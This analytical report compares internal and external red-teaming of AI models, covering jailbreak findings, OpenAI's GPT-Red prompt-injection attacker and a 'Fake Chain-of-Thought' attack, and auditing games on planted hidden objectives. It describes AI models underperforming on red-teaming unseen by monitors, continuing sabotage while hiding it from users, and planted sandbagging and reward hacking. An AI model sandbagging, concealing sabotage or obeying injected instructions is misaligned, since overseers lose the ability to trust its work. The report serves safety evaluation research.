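| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could learn the method | High: simple to begin with, and public within days |

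A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0 without further scoring. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding probably belongs there, even though anyone could have copied the method. But if the bypass gives attackers even a slight gain, the other three scores also count, and at least one of them is high. The rating therefore depends on whether the gain is zero or just small, and Anthropic's test on easy vulnerabilities can't settle that.

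Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it at that time would have been severe. The same output would score zero today because every scanner can detect the vulnerability. This is a sensible way to measure the harm that one jailbreak adds, but it also means that a jailbreak of one company's model scores as less severe whenever another company releases a capable model with weaker safeguards.

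The rule against lowering a level stops a developer from explaining away an inconvenient total, but the developer can still decide from the start that the capability gain was zero, or choose which models to compare.

CNAS had proposed its own four criteria a little earlier: how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on, how dangerous the results are, how many people could obtain it, and whether it works for single questions, conversations or long autonomous tasks. The last criterion would have distinguished AISI's first jailbreak from its later version. CNAS also wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported attack and try it on other companies' models before the government responds. Had they done this in June, the comparison Anthropic made would have come from agencies with less to gain from the result.

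### The cost of the fix

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks Amazon's method in over 99% of cases but flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The company gives no figure for this increase, although it published one for its Constitutional Classifiers in 2025.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions at launch, which is the closest figure to a baseline. Because it also covers biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model, and some of those requests must have been harmful, we can't use it to tell how many programmers Fable 5 wrongly blocked before or after the fix. Complaints had already begun by June, when CyberScoop reported that IT workers couldn't get the model to perform basic defensive tasks.

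Moussouris had warned that a fix would slow down defenders, and in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* she writes that it has. A blocked user still gets an answer from Opus 4.8, so a defender with an easy bug may lose very little. An attacker with an easy bug also loses very little, because Opus 4.8 could also find the same vulnerabilities. If Anthropic is right about the severity of the finding, the fix did little for safety in the cases Amazon reported. The fix would be more useful if the bypass could also have found harder vulnerabilities, but Anthropic says it didn't.

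The extra blocking may not last. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes an update that narrowed the model's biology filter, which had been blocking requests that were almost certainly benign.

Anthropic also opened a new programme on HackerOne for reporting jailbreaks of Fable 5's hacking safeguards. It doesn't seem to have published any results. A separate bounty programme, 0DIN, had tried its catalogue of known jailbreaks on Fable 5 on the first day. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 worked, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. Hall doesn't give the severity of each, so the 11 could all be trivial or include something worse than Amazon's. The shutdown also cut 0DIN's testing short.

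### Missed, or outside the brief?

Anthropic hasn't said whether any of its staff tried Amazon's approach before the launch. It trained a classifier against the method only afterwards, which suggests that nobody had, but staff might also have seen it work and judged it harmless. Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably benign, to leave a margin for error. It considers it a minor failure when one of these gets through, and it puts the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June in this category.

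Earlier testers had come close to finding this bypass. ALICE noticed that the filters were inconsistent about borderline requests, and both successes in the public bounty were on simpler tasks that defenders might also perform. AISI had already got answers from the model about finding vulnerabilities. So Anthropic knew before the launch that its safeguards could be bypassed in roughly this area, even if it didn't know about this particular bypass.

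The testers' instructions probably explain much of the rest. Most testers had to make the model complete an offensive task from Anthropic's list, and the company was most interested in jailbreaks that worked on nearly every task on the list. Anthropic also asks for universal jailbreaks in its standing scheme, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. A bounty hunter who persuaded Fable 5 to repair faulty code might reasonably have thought there was nothing to report. AISI was free to test as it liked, and it was one of the testers that found a weakness in the same area.

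The bypass is weak evidence that outsiders have special insight. The method was so simple that a second internal team could probably have found it in an afternoon if asked to check whether refused requests got through in a more innocent form.

Amazon was only partly an outsider. It had invested in Anthropic and was a partner in the programme that gave trusted organisations access to Mythos. Moussouris writes that Amazon's researchers ran the same code through both Mythos and Fable 5. But Amazon could take its finding straight to the White House. An Anthropic employee with the same result would probably have filed a low-priority report, and the model would have stayed online.

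## GPT-5.6 Sol: one model, several testers, different results

Testers disagreed about whether GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the general public on 9 July 2026, has a universal jailbreak. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before the release, often within hours. FAR.AI tried 1,500 attacks the week after the release and found no universal jailbreak. OpenAI's own automated testing had found one that partly worked, which OpenAI then blocked.

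### GPT-Red

OpenAI has an internal attacker called GPT-Red, a language model it trained mainly to find prompt injections. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes the training as self-play, in which GPT-Red and a group of defending models improve against each other. Each exercise specifies what GPT-Red controls, such as the body of an email or a banner on a web page, and what counts as a successful attack. GPT-Red sends an attack, receives the defender's response and tries again. It gets a reward when an attack works, and the defender gets one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop working and GPT-Red has to find new ones.

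GPT-Red could eventually break nearly every model OpenAI tried it on, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, so Sol's resistance to GPT-Red partly reflects training against the same attacker, although OpenAI tested it on scenarios kept out of that training.

OpenAI has given at least three figures for how often GPT-Red's attacks work on GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which the attacker is the user. It fails less than 10% of the time against one type of attack. According to MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red*, some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks still work on GPT-5.6 a little under 23% of the time. These figures can all be true because the lowest averages over every attempt, while the highest covers only attacks that OpenAI selected for their strength. An attacker would also select strong attacks, so the highest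 figure is probably the best guide to what a skilled attacker could do.

OpenAI also compared GPT-Red with people by recreating the indirect prompt injection competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported on, with the older GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human red teamers in 13%. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement how many attempts each side made, and GPT-Red had also practised at length on a range of models, some of them OpenAI's own.

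The two percentages don't show whether GPT-Red found everything the people did. GPT-Red failed in 16% of the scenarios and people succeeded in 13%, so people could have succeeded only in scenarios where GPT-Red failed. Judging whether GPT-Red could replace human testers would require knowing in how many scenarios both succeeded.

MIT Technology Review reports that GPT-Red is poor at attacks that need a back-and-forth conversation, which human attackers find easy, and not yet very good at using images. People still find attacks it misses, and OpenAI sometimes gives it one of these and asks for every variation. This is consistent with *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), in which Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI write that automated methods usually produce either varied attacks or effective ones, and rarely both.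 Dylan Hunn, who co-created GPT-Red, praises its persistence in "drilling down into an attack that it has discovered." Such persistence is good for finding the worst version of a flaw, but it helps less with finding a wide range of flaws.

GPT-Red has also acted as an external tester of another company's system, an AI agent from Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation of the agent, then got the real one to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

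### Two discoveries of one attack

OpenAI says an early version of GPT-Red discovered a new class of attack, which it calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought". Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. The attack plants false reasoning, which the model treats as a conclusion it has already reached. The attack worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time.

After MIT Technology Review published its article, a team unconnected to OpenAI wrote in to say it had developed an attack very similar to GPT-Red's at around the same time. The work was part of a winning entry in a hackathon that OpenAI had launched in August 2025, in which outsiders looked for flaws in the smaller version of gpt-oss. OpenAI replied that GPT-Red had found its version before the team first mentioned theirs in a blog post, and updated its paper to acknowledge the team's work.

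OpenAI's reply doesn't settle who found the attack first, because it compares the date OpenAI found the attack with the date the other team announced it. The other team must have found it some time before announcing it.

Both teams found the attack, which matters more here than who found it first. This is a rare documented case of overlap between an internal red team and an outside one, and the outsiders presumably used far less computing power. Even without GPT-Red, OpenAI could have learned of the attack from its own hackathon.

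The case also makes it harder to say what "the insiders" know. A very similar attack had won a prize in OpenAI's hackathon, yet OpenAI presented GPT-Red's version as new without mentioning the entry. The people who ran the hackathon may not have talked to the people who built GPT-Red, or neither group may have noticed the similarity. The overlap became public only because the prize-winning team read a magazine article and complained. Outsiders may also have found attacks similar to some of GPT-Red's other discoveries without anyone pointing out the overlap.

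### AISI's jailbreaks

GPT-Red looks for ways to hijack a model. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes OpenAI's separate automated search for universal jailbreaks, which used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100 chip. OpenAI tested the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks that can take hundreds of steps, to see whether it would let the model finish a task without any safeguard intervening.

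With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% for the model without a jailbreak, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's abilities. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0%, which fell to 0% after OpenAI strengthened them.

That 0% applies to one attack. OpenAI acknowledges that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model and aims to make them hard to find. In a different internal test, run without Sol's full safeguards, Sol resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5 had.

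AISI and OpenAI worked in rounds. AISI reported jailbreaks, and OpenAI changed the system in response. AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round. Some let the model complete long tasks such as discovering vulnerabilities and writing exploits, apparently without reducing its performance on public benchmarks. AISI could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor and the exact wording of its policy, and could immediately see how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. OpenAI points out that real attackers would not get this feedback. Before launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

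Four private red-teaming organisations also tested the safeguards for over a month, starting on 3 June, with much the same access. OpenAI says it fixed all their findings before launch, but doesn't say how many there were.

The safeguards chapter of the first system card, which OpenAI published on 26 June for a limited preview of the model, included none of this outside jailbreak testing. The card did include the automated search and its fall from 10% to 0%. OpenAI may have been waiting for the outside teams to finish, but for two weeks readers saw only the more flattering result.

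GPT-5.6 Sol is one of the better cases of outsiders finding flaws that an internal team had missed. OpenAI had put substantial resources into searching for this kind of flaw, and it still had to reproduce and fix the jailbreaks AISI reported. It's much less clear that OpenAI's staff would have been unlikely to find them in the same number of hours, because OpenAI reports results from its automated search but not from any staff who looked for jailbreaks by hand.

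AISI also has a lot of practice. Its researcher Xander Davies says in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that his team had worked on universal jailbreaks with most of the leading developers for two years. The team had already found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of work. The Decoder reports that it worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied. A company might need two years to build a team with this much experience, but it could do so.

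FAR.AI's summary of the talk puts AISI's success rate across frontier models at 100%. If AISI always gets through, the time it took is a better measure of Sol's safeguards than the fact that it succeeded. AISI still couldn't reliably complete a long attack on Fable 5 after about two days, while developing a universal jailbreak for Sol often took hours. That suggests Fable 5 was harder to break, as long as AISI had similar access to both models, which neither company has made clear.

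### FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks

FAR.AI's test gave Sol and Fable 5 the same score. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. A program combined these at random into 1,000 complete attacks, and one experienced red teamer built another 500. FAR.AI then ran all 1,500 attacks on each model through the paid interface available to any developer.

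An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. To save money, FAR.AI first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and dropped it unless it worked on at least four. The remaining attacks had to work on at least half of another 24 requests before FAR.AI ran them on the full set.

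| Model | Random attacks that were universal | Expert-guided attacks that were universal | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 | 448 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 | 249 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 448 attacks on Grok share many techniques, so they may not be 448 separate flaws. But the differences between the models are far too large to be due to chance.

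The expert's attacks were about 12 times as likely as the random ones to be universal on Grok, and about 26 times as likely on Gemini. But the expert and the random search did best in nearly the same domains. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert had improved attacks on the same weak points rather than found different ones. Because both drew on the same 67 techniques, this doesn't show that human experts in general find the same weaknesses as a random search.

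A score of zero does not prove that Sol has no universal jailbreaks. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. FAR.AI's techniques can form more than 100 million attacks, so around 300,000 of them could still be universal jailbreaks of Sol. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, calls the test a floor rather than a certificate of safety. It estimates that an attacker using this kind of search would spend more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak of Sol or Fable 5, if one exists, compared with $58 for Grok. An expert who needs only a few hours would spend much less than $14,000.

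The automatic graders also made the test harder to pass than the 75% threshold suggests. People checked 600 responses and found that the graders had missed 23.6% of the real successes. For hacking, the graders missed 11.4%, so a jailbreak would have to work on roughly 85% of requests to score 75%. In biology they missed about a third, and at that rate even a jailbreak that always worked would score about 67% and fail. The rate must vary between jailbreaks, because ten did pass in biology on an older model, Grok 4.3. This probably makes little difference to the ranking, but the result of "no universal jailbreaks" partly reflects strict grading.

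### Which differences explain the results?

| | OpenAI's automated search | Private teams | AISI | FAR.AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date and version | By 26 June, before general release | From 3 June, before general release | Several rounds before general release | Week of 13 July, released model |
| Access | The developer's own | Copy of the product, the monitor's reasoning and classifier labels | The monitor's reasoning, classifier labels and policy wording | Public programming interface |
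| Domain | Cyber | Cyber and biology | Cyber | Cyber and four kinds of weapon |
| Threshold for "universal" | No cut-off; share of CyberGym tasks solved | Forbidden output on several examples | No figure published | 75% of requests in a domain |
| Method | Several kinds of automated search | People and automated tools | Not published | Fixed combinations of known techniques |
| Effort | Over 700,000 chip hours | Over a month | Often hours per jailbreak | 1,500 attacks |
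| Result | Best attack fell from 10% to 0% | No count published; all findings fixed | Universal jailbreaks in every round | None |

The thresholds probably don't explain why AISI succeeded and FAR.AI didn't. Davies defines a universal jailbreak as one that helps with harmful processes needing many interactions with the model. Meeting that definition seems harder than passing FAR.AI's test, which involved a request and at most a scripted follow-up. AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked on every request it was tried on, so it would have passed a 75% threshold even with graders that missed one success in nine. FAR.AI also screened Sol at medium reasoning, which should have made Sol easier to break.

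The difference in methods is a more likely explanation. FAR.AI deliberately left out adaptive attacks and used only fixed ones, which Timm and colleagues note tend to stop working on the best-defended models. One omitted adaptive method, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, is partly Davies's own work. AISI hasn't said whether it used that method on Sol, but its testers could at least see each result and adapt. Nasr and colleagues found a similar gap between fixed and adaptive attacks on GPT-5 Mini.

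Using conversations instead of single prompts can change a test's results as much as adapting the attacks. Cisco, which sells AI security products, compared the two methods on 15 models. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.74% of the time with single prompts and 24.68% in longer conversations. The rate rose from 18.10% to 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro but fell by almost 35 percentage points for Amazon's Nova Lite. So a model's rank can depend on whether a tester uses single prompts or conversations.

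Access must have helped AISI too, since an attacker who can see which classifier flagged an attempt knows what to change next. OpenAI says this visibility let the private teams probe weak points far more systematically than ordinary access would have. Nobody has published how long AISI would have needed without it. It could be two days or two months, which greatly affects how worried people should be about the jailbreaks.

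OpenAI's fixes could also explain the whole disagreement, because AISI attacked versions from before the general release and FAR.AI attacked the model after OpenAI had dealt with AISI's reports. AISI expected similar jailbreaks to turn up, which counts against this explanation, but its expectation is weaker evidence than a test. The disagreement isn't unique to Sol, since AISI also broke GPT-5.5 and FAR.AI later found no universal jailbreaks of it. But OpenAI had updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after AISI's attack too, so those results do little to show whether the fixes explain the disagreement.

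AISI could easily test this by retrying its old jailbreaks on the released model through an ordinary account, then spending a fixed number of hours looking for new ones. If the old jailbreaks fail but AISI still finds new ones within hours, neither the fixes nor the special access can explain much of the gap.

Even two tests of the model without its added safeguards can give different results. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risk, tested Sol before release with the system-level biology filters off. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a refusal rate of 66% on high-risk biology prompts. OpenAI tested the model without its monitors and found that it avoided unsafe answers to 94.3% of the most severe biology prompts. The two tests used different prompts, and an answer can be safe without being a refusal, for instance if it leaves out the dangerous part.

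SecureBio compares Sol's 66% refusal rate with more than 90% for the best models, but the figures for those models include system-level safeguards as well as the models' own refusals. OpenAI measured a 94.8% catch rate for its filters on its own test set. If they caught the same share of the prompts that Sol failed to refuse, about 2% of SecureBio's prompts would get through. The real figure is probably higher, because prompts that get past the model may well get past the filters too.

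### When a model does the testing

Internal testing increasingly depends on models, which may not perform as well as they can. In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that Astra had underperformed on safety research tasks, including red teaming, and that OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed it.

This doesn't undermine the results for Sol, which came before Astra's release. AISI had also tested whether Sol would sabotage AI safety research and found no confirmed case of unprompted sabotage. When AISI gave Sol tasks where sabotage had already begun, the model actively continued it in about 1% of runs. In 76% of those, it mentioned the sabotage in its reasoning but not in its messages to the user. AISI cautioned that its scenarios were limited and that Sol sometimes suspected a test.

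Astra's behaviour is still a serious problem for any developer that relies on a model like it to find flaws. A short list of flaws can come from a thorough test of a safe system or from a tester that held back. Outright refusal is less of a problem because people notice it. FAR.AI found that commercial models often refused to rate its harmful requests, so it used models with downloadable weights instead. Developers get no such warning when a model quietly underperforms, and running the same model repeatedly won't help if it holds back in the same way each time.

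GPT-Red is probably less likely to hold back than a general-purpose model, because doing so would have reduced its rewards throughout training. This is a reason for some confidence, but it is not a measurement. Human testers can also be lazy or cautious, but they are unlikely to all avoid the same flaws. An outside team with its own people or another company's model would therefore be a useful check, although a developer could get some of the same benefit by running a rival's model itself.

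A developer can also give its automated tester a system with a known flaw and see whether the tester reports it. But Astra often suspects that it is in a test, so it might search harder for the planted flaw than for real ones.

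## Models with a flaw planted in advance

Planting known flaws can catch a tester that holds back, and it can also let researchers measure coverage. In a real system, they can only estimate coverage because nobody has the full list of flaws.

In an auditing game, one group trains a flaw into a model, and another group looks for it without knowing what it is.

### People looking for planted flaws

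In an auditing game at Anthropic, Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and then trained it to conceal that objective (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, March 2025). The objective was reward hacking, which means exploiting errors in the automatic scoring that developers use in training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found it. With only four teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

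*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game at AISI, in which the flaw was sandbagging, where a model does worse on a test than it could. A red team from AISI and FAR.AI prepared five models. It trained two of them to underperform unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger, which let the team prove that they could do better. The other three were harmless decoys, including one that sometimes switched languages while reasoning and a small model padded out to look like a large one.

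AISI's auditors spent 160 person-hours on the five models and classified one correctly. They flagged all three decoys and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar," which was one of the sandbaggers. They then got another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models. This time they caught Cedar and cleared one decoy, but they lost confidence in their one correct answer, so they finished with two out of five, about as good as random guessing. Taylor and colleagues think the auditors would probably have caught the other sandbagger if they'd had time to retrain it on the right task.

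The auditor did much better in a later game at Anthropic. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two benign ones. Petri, an automated red-teaming agent, produced about 2,100 test conversations. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real pre-release audits, then classified all five models correctly within two hours. Petri's own summaries and scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded damning conversations with the other two, but averaging over thousands of transcripts obscured them.

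Bowman knew that he was looking for sabotage, and nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide it. AISI's red team, by contrast, tried to mislead the auditors. An auditor's success rate therefore means little without some idea of how hard the flaw was to find.

The auditors in both games worked for the organisation that ran the game, so the results are evidence about methods, time and access, but not about whether an outsider would have noticed something that an employee missed.

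### Automated auditors

A person can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, and expert auditors are scarce. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes three language-model agents that can replay a game from scratch as often as researchers like.

One of them, the investigator, played the game from Marks and colleagues and found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its early ideas. When Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%. If runs were independent and somebody recognised the right answer whenever it came up, four would be enough to reach 43%. So the agents probably got stuck on the same wrong ideas, or some right ones were lost when the findings were combined. Anthropic also used this game to develop the investigator, so the figures may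 overstate its ability.

The investigator did well mainly when it could search the training data and use interpretability tools, which inspect a model's internal activity. A developer's staff can usually get both kinds of access, which outsiders with only a chat window don't have.

Another agent starts from a description of a behaviour and builds a test for it. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it. The two agents worked on different flaws, so 13% and 88% aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that confirming a suspected flaw is much easier than thinking of it.

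The last agent, which red-teams a model broadly, found seven of ten planted behaviours, although a person had to review many suspicious-looking conversations to identify them. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post complained that the agents had missed the more dangerous behaviours, such as sandbagging on research and writing code that only appears to solve a problem. Both occur only when a model is doing a particular kind of work, so the agent may not have given the models enough of it.

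### Fifty-six models and sixteen tries at each

Ten behaviours is still a small sample. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers, points out that with a handful of models, nobody can tell whether a tool works in general or only on models built that way.

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models by training each of 14 behaviours, from flattering the user to quietly favouring Russia's interests, into the same Llama model in four ways. Half the models learned from example conversations that showed the behaviour, and half from 40,000 invented documents that described it. The researchers then used either a milder or a stricter method to train the models not to confess. After the stricter training, the models confessed only about 1% to 2% of the time.

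The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every run with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. This scoring is generous, since people would soon stop taking a human team seriously if it reported nine false alarms with every real flaw. AISI's game counted false alarms against its auditors, which is partly why they did so badly.

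| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Runs that found the flaw |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Results of Petri's test conversations | 30.9% |
| A tool that adjusts the model's internals to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| One of three unusual ways of sampling text from the model | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same, with a helper model that writes many varied inputs | 51.6–58.0% |

Some tools did harm. The honesty tool often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted its time on these.

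The unusual ways of sampling gave the agent more access than most public interfaces offer, but this didn't help when the agent had to come up with the inputs itself. One of them lets the model continue raw text, and in two-thirds of the runs that offered it, the agent never tried it. The helper model raised the success rate by roughly 17 to 23 percentage points without giving the agent any more access to the target. Insiders' better access may therefore help them less than it seems to, unless they also have a good way of using it.

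Success also varied widely between flaws. In the table below, counts out of 64 runs cover all four versions of a behaviour, and counts out of 16 runs cover one version.

| Planted behaviour | Chat only | With another tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Withholds information from users who might harm animals | 60 of 64 | 37 of 64 with Petri's results |
| Agrees with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64 with Petri's results |
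| Is sceptical of AI regulation | 1 of 16 | 8 of 16 with an interpretability tool, 15 of 16 with text completion and a helper |
| Gives only praise to Anthropic researchers | Rarely | 15 of 16 when the model writes the user's messages, with a helper |

With Petri's results, the agent got better at finding one behaviour and worse at finding another, because it relied on those results instead of exploring for itself. A team that starts from someone else's list of findings can miss flaws for the same reason.

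The repeated runs also directly measure the agent's consistency. With the interpretability tool, it discovered the scepticism about regulation in eight of 16 runs. If we picked two of the 16 runs at random and called one the internal team and the other the external team, their results would differ 53% of the time. In about a quarter of pairs, the "external" run would find the flaw that the "internal" run missed, even though both were the same program with the same tools.

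The imbalance can be much larger when the two have different tools. If the insider had only chat and the outsider had text completion with a helper, the outsider would find a flaw that the insider missed about 88% of the time.

### Do planted flaws resemble real ones?

Planted flaws may be easier to find than flaws that arise in ordinary training. Training a model narrowly on one behaviour changes a small part of its internals, and Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this can leave traces an auditor could use. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) presents two methods that compare a model with a reference version, one using the weights and the other using the outputs. AISI barred its auditors from working out which models theirs came from, since that would have let them make such comparisons. A flaw that developed gradually over months of training might be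 much harder to isolate.

Planted flaws may also be harder to find. AISI's red team directly trained its models to underperform, so the models never had to plan how to do it. A model that decided on its own to underperform might reveal this in its written reasoning. Taylor and colleagues think such a model could be easier to detect, or harder if it adapted to the auditors' attempts to detect it.

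Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways, because nobody knows which training method produces flaws most like those of future models. In their own tests, success varied with the training. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned their flaws from documents and had the milder training against confessing. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stricter training. Text completion with a helper found over 80% of the flaws learned from documents, but only about 31% of those learned from conversations. In the hardest group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

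This is a good reply for comparing tools or teams, since one that does better on all four kinds of model is probably better. But it doesn't show that the percentages apply to real flaws, so 35.5% shouldn't be taken as the share of real flaws that an agent would find.

Some evidence also comes from flaws that nobody planted. Anthropic reports that its red-teaming agent found the "spiritual bliss" state of Claude 4, in which conversations drift towards spiritual themes. Sheshadri and colleagues accidentally put a flaw into their own models, some of which continued past the end of a reply and wrote the user's next message. This happened in about a fifth of the transcripts, almost always with models that had the stricter training.

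The people who built the models missed this flaw at first, although it appeared in 66.3% of the worst-affected model's responses. Their early checks were designed to measure the planted behaviour and whether the models confessed to it. They found the flaw only when they had a program scan 11,060 transcripts for anything unplanned. They traced it to a bug in the training data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. The rate in the worst-affected model fell to 0.6%.

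### A matched experiment

A third party could test whether external teams find flaws that internal teams miss by planting flaws in a set of models, adding some decoys, and giving the models to several teams of each kind. Every team would get the same hours, tools and access, and the third party would count the flaws each team found and its false alarms. AISI's game had one team of auditors, Treutlein and colleagues had one human auditor, and AuditBench used a single program, so none of them compared internal and external teams.

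Comparing staff with outsiders in this way would take a lot of work. If staff find 35% of the flaws and outsiders find 50%, the organisers would need about 170 audits on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, though fewer might be enough if both sides audited the same models. At AISI's pace of 48 person-hours per model, 340 audits would take one person about eight years of full-time work. At Bowman's pace, they would take less than four weeks, but only if the flaws were as easy to find as his.

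The choice of flaws also limits what the experiment can show. If the developer's staff choose them, the list will contain only flaws that insiders can imagine, which are the ones outsiders are least needed to find. The third party could instead take half its ideas from staff and half from outsiders. If outsiders think differently from staff, testers in each group should be better at finding flaws suggested by people like them.

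Giving internal and external teams the same access would also remove an advantage that insiders have in practice. Some internal teams could therefore keep their usual access, including to the training data, while the rest work under the same conditions as the outsiders. Comparing the two internal groups' results would show how much the extra access helps.

A cheaper version would use agents instead of people. Developers and outside organisations could each submit an auditing agent, and the third party could run each agent many times on the same unpublished models. AuditBench's models and their flaws are public, so an agent's makers could tune it to them. The test would compare the methods that insiders and outsiders have built, but not their own insight.

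## Browser bugs and website usability: how far separate testers overlap

Nobody seems to have run the matched experiment on AI systems, but there is partial evidence from two older fields. Google's and Mozilla's records of security bugs in their browsers usually show whether an employee or an outsider reported each one. Usability researchers, who study how easily people can use a product, have had several professional teams test the same website separately.

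### What employees and outsiders find in browsers

For *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues collected the valid security reports on Firefox and Chromium, the open-source project behind most of Google Chrome.

| | Chromium | Firefox |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Period | September 2008 to September 2022 | January 2012 to September 2022 |
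| Valid reports, including duplicates | 25,358 | 6,066 |
| From employees and their tools | 13,137 (52%) | 4,229 (70%) |
| From outsiders | 12,221 (48%) | 1,837 (30%) |
| Share of employees' reports about released versions | 50.1% | 45.9% |
| Share of outsiders' reports about released versions | 78.9% | 57.8% |

Employees filed 61% of the Chromium reports in 2019, but outsiders filed 60% in 2021. The split probably depends a good deal on how much effort each group makes.

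Outsiders mostly report bugs in released versions, although anyone can test development versions. For Chromium, 1,297 outsiders reported bugs in released versions and 198 in development versions. This makes outsiders look good, because employees had already missed many of the bugs in released versions, and outsiders could no longer find the ones employees had caught.

The two groups also report different types of bug. In Chromium, employees most often reported that the browser read or wrote outside the memory set aside for a task (32.5% of their reports), while outsiders most often reported that it used memory it had already freed. In Firefox, both groups most often reported reads or writes outside the set-aside memory, but employees found the most bugs in the part that speeds up JavaScript, and outsiders found the most in the part that represents the contents of a web page.

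Atefi and colleagues conclude that bounty programmes complement the expertise of internal teams. The differences between the two groups are statistically significant, but with 25,000 reports even a small difference would be. Some of the differences also come from which version people tested. Among bugs in released versions of Chromium, the first type of memory error is the most common for both groups.

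Tools may explain some of the rest. Google's ClusterFuzz system feeds junk data to the browser until something crashes, then files a report automatically. If such a system finds mostly one type of bug, employees will seem to specialise in that type, even though an outsider with a similar system would find the same bugs.

Outsiders file more of the reports on critical bugs, the most serious kind, than employees do. But the programmes pay more for severe bugs, so an outsider who finds a trivial one may not bother to report it. Employees have less reason to skip reporting trivial bugs.

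Companies also use bounty hunters as stand-ins for real attackers, and the bug records allow a rough check of how well the two match. Atefi and colleagues identified 37 Chromium bugs and 18 Firefox bugs that attackers had exploited. All 37 Chromium bugs affected released versions. In Firefox, attackers most often exploited a component called XPConnect, in which outsiders seldom reported bugs. With only 18 cases, this could be chance, but it's a reason not to assume that hunters look where attackers do.

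### Why bounties are cheap

Bounty programmes find many bugs for what they cost. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) reports that over three years Chrome's programme paid about $580,000 in 501 bounties and Firefox's paid about $570,000 in 190. That averages about $1,160 a bug for Chrome and $3,000 for Firefox. The programmes contributed 28% of the vulnerabilities Chrome patched and announced in that period, and 24% of Firefox's.

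Network Computing quotes their comparison of bounty costs with salaries. Bounties cost $485 a day for Chrome and $658 for Firefox, while one developer on a browser security team would cost about $500 a day. To match the bounties' cost per bug, a Chrome employee would have had to find more than three bugs a week, given the 501 found through bounties. A Firefox employee would have had to find about one a week, which seems much more achievable. These figures leave out the staff time spent checking reports, including invalid ones.

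The low price of bounties doesn't show that outsiders are better at finding bugs, because a company pays its employees even in weeks when they find nothing and doesn't pay bounty hunters for such weeks. Finifter and colleagues found that most people who received a reward got only one, and that bounty hunting typically pays less than a full-time job.

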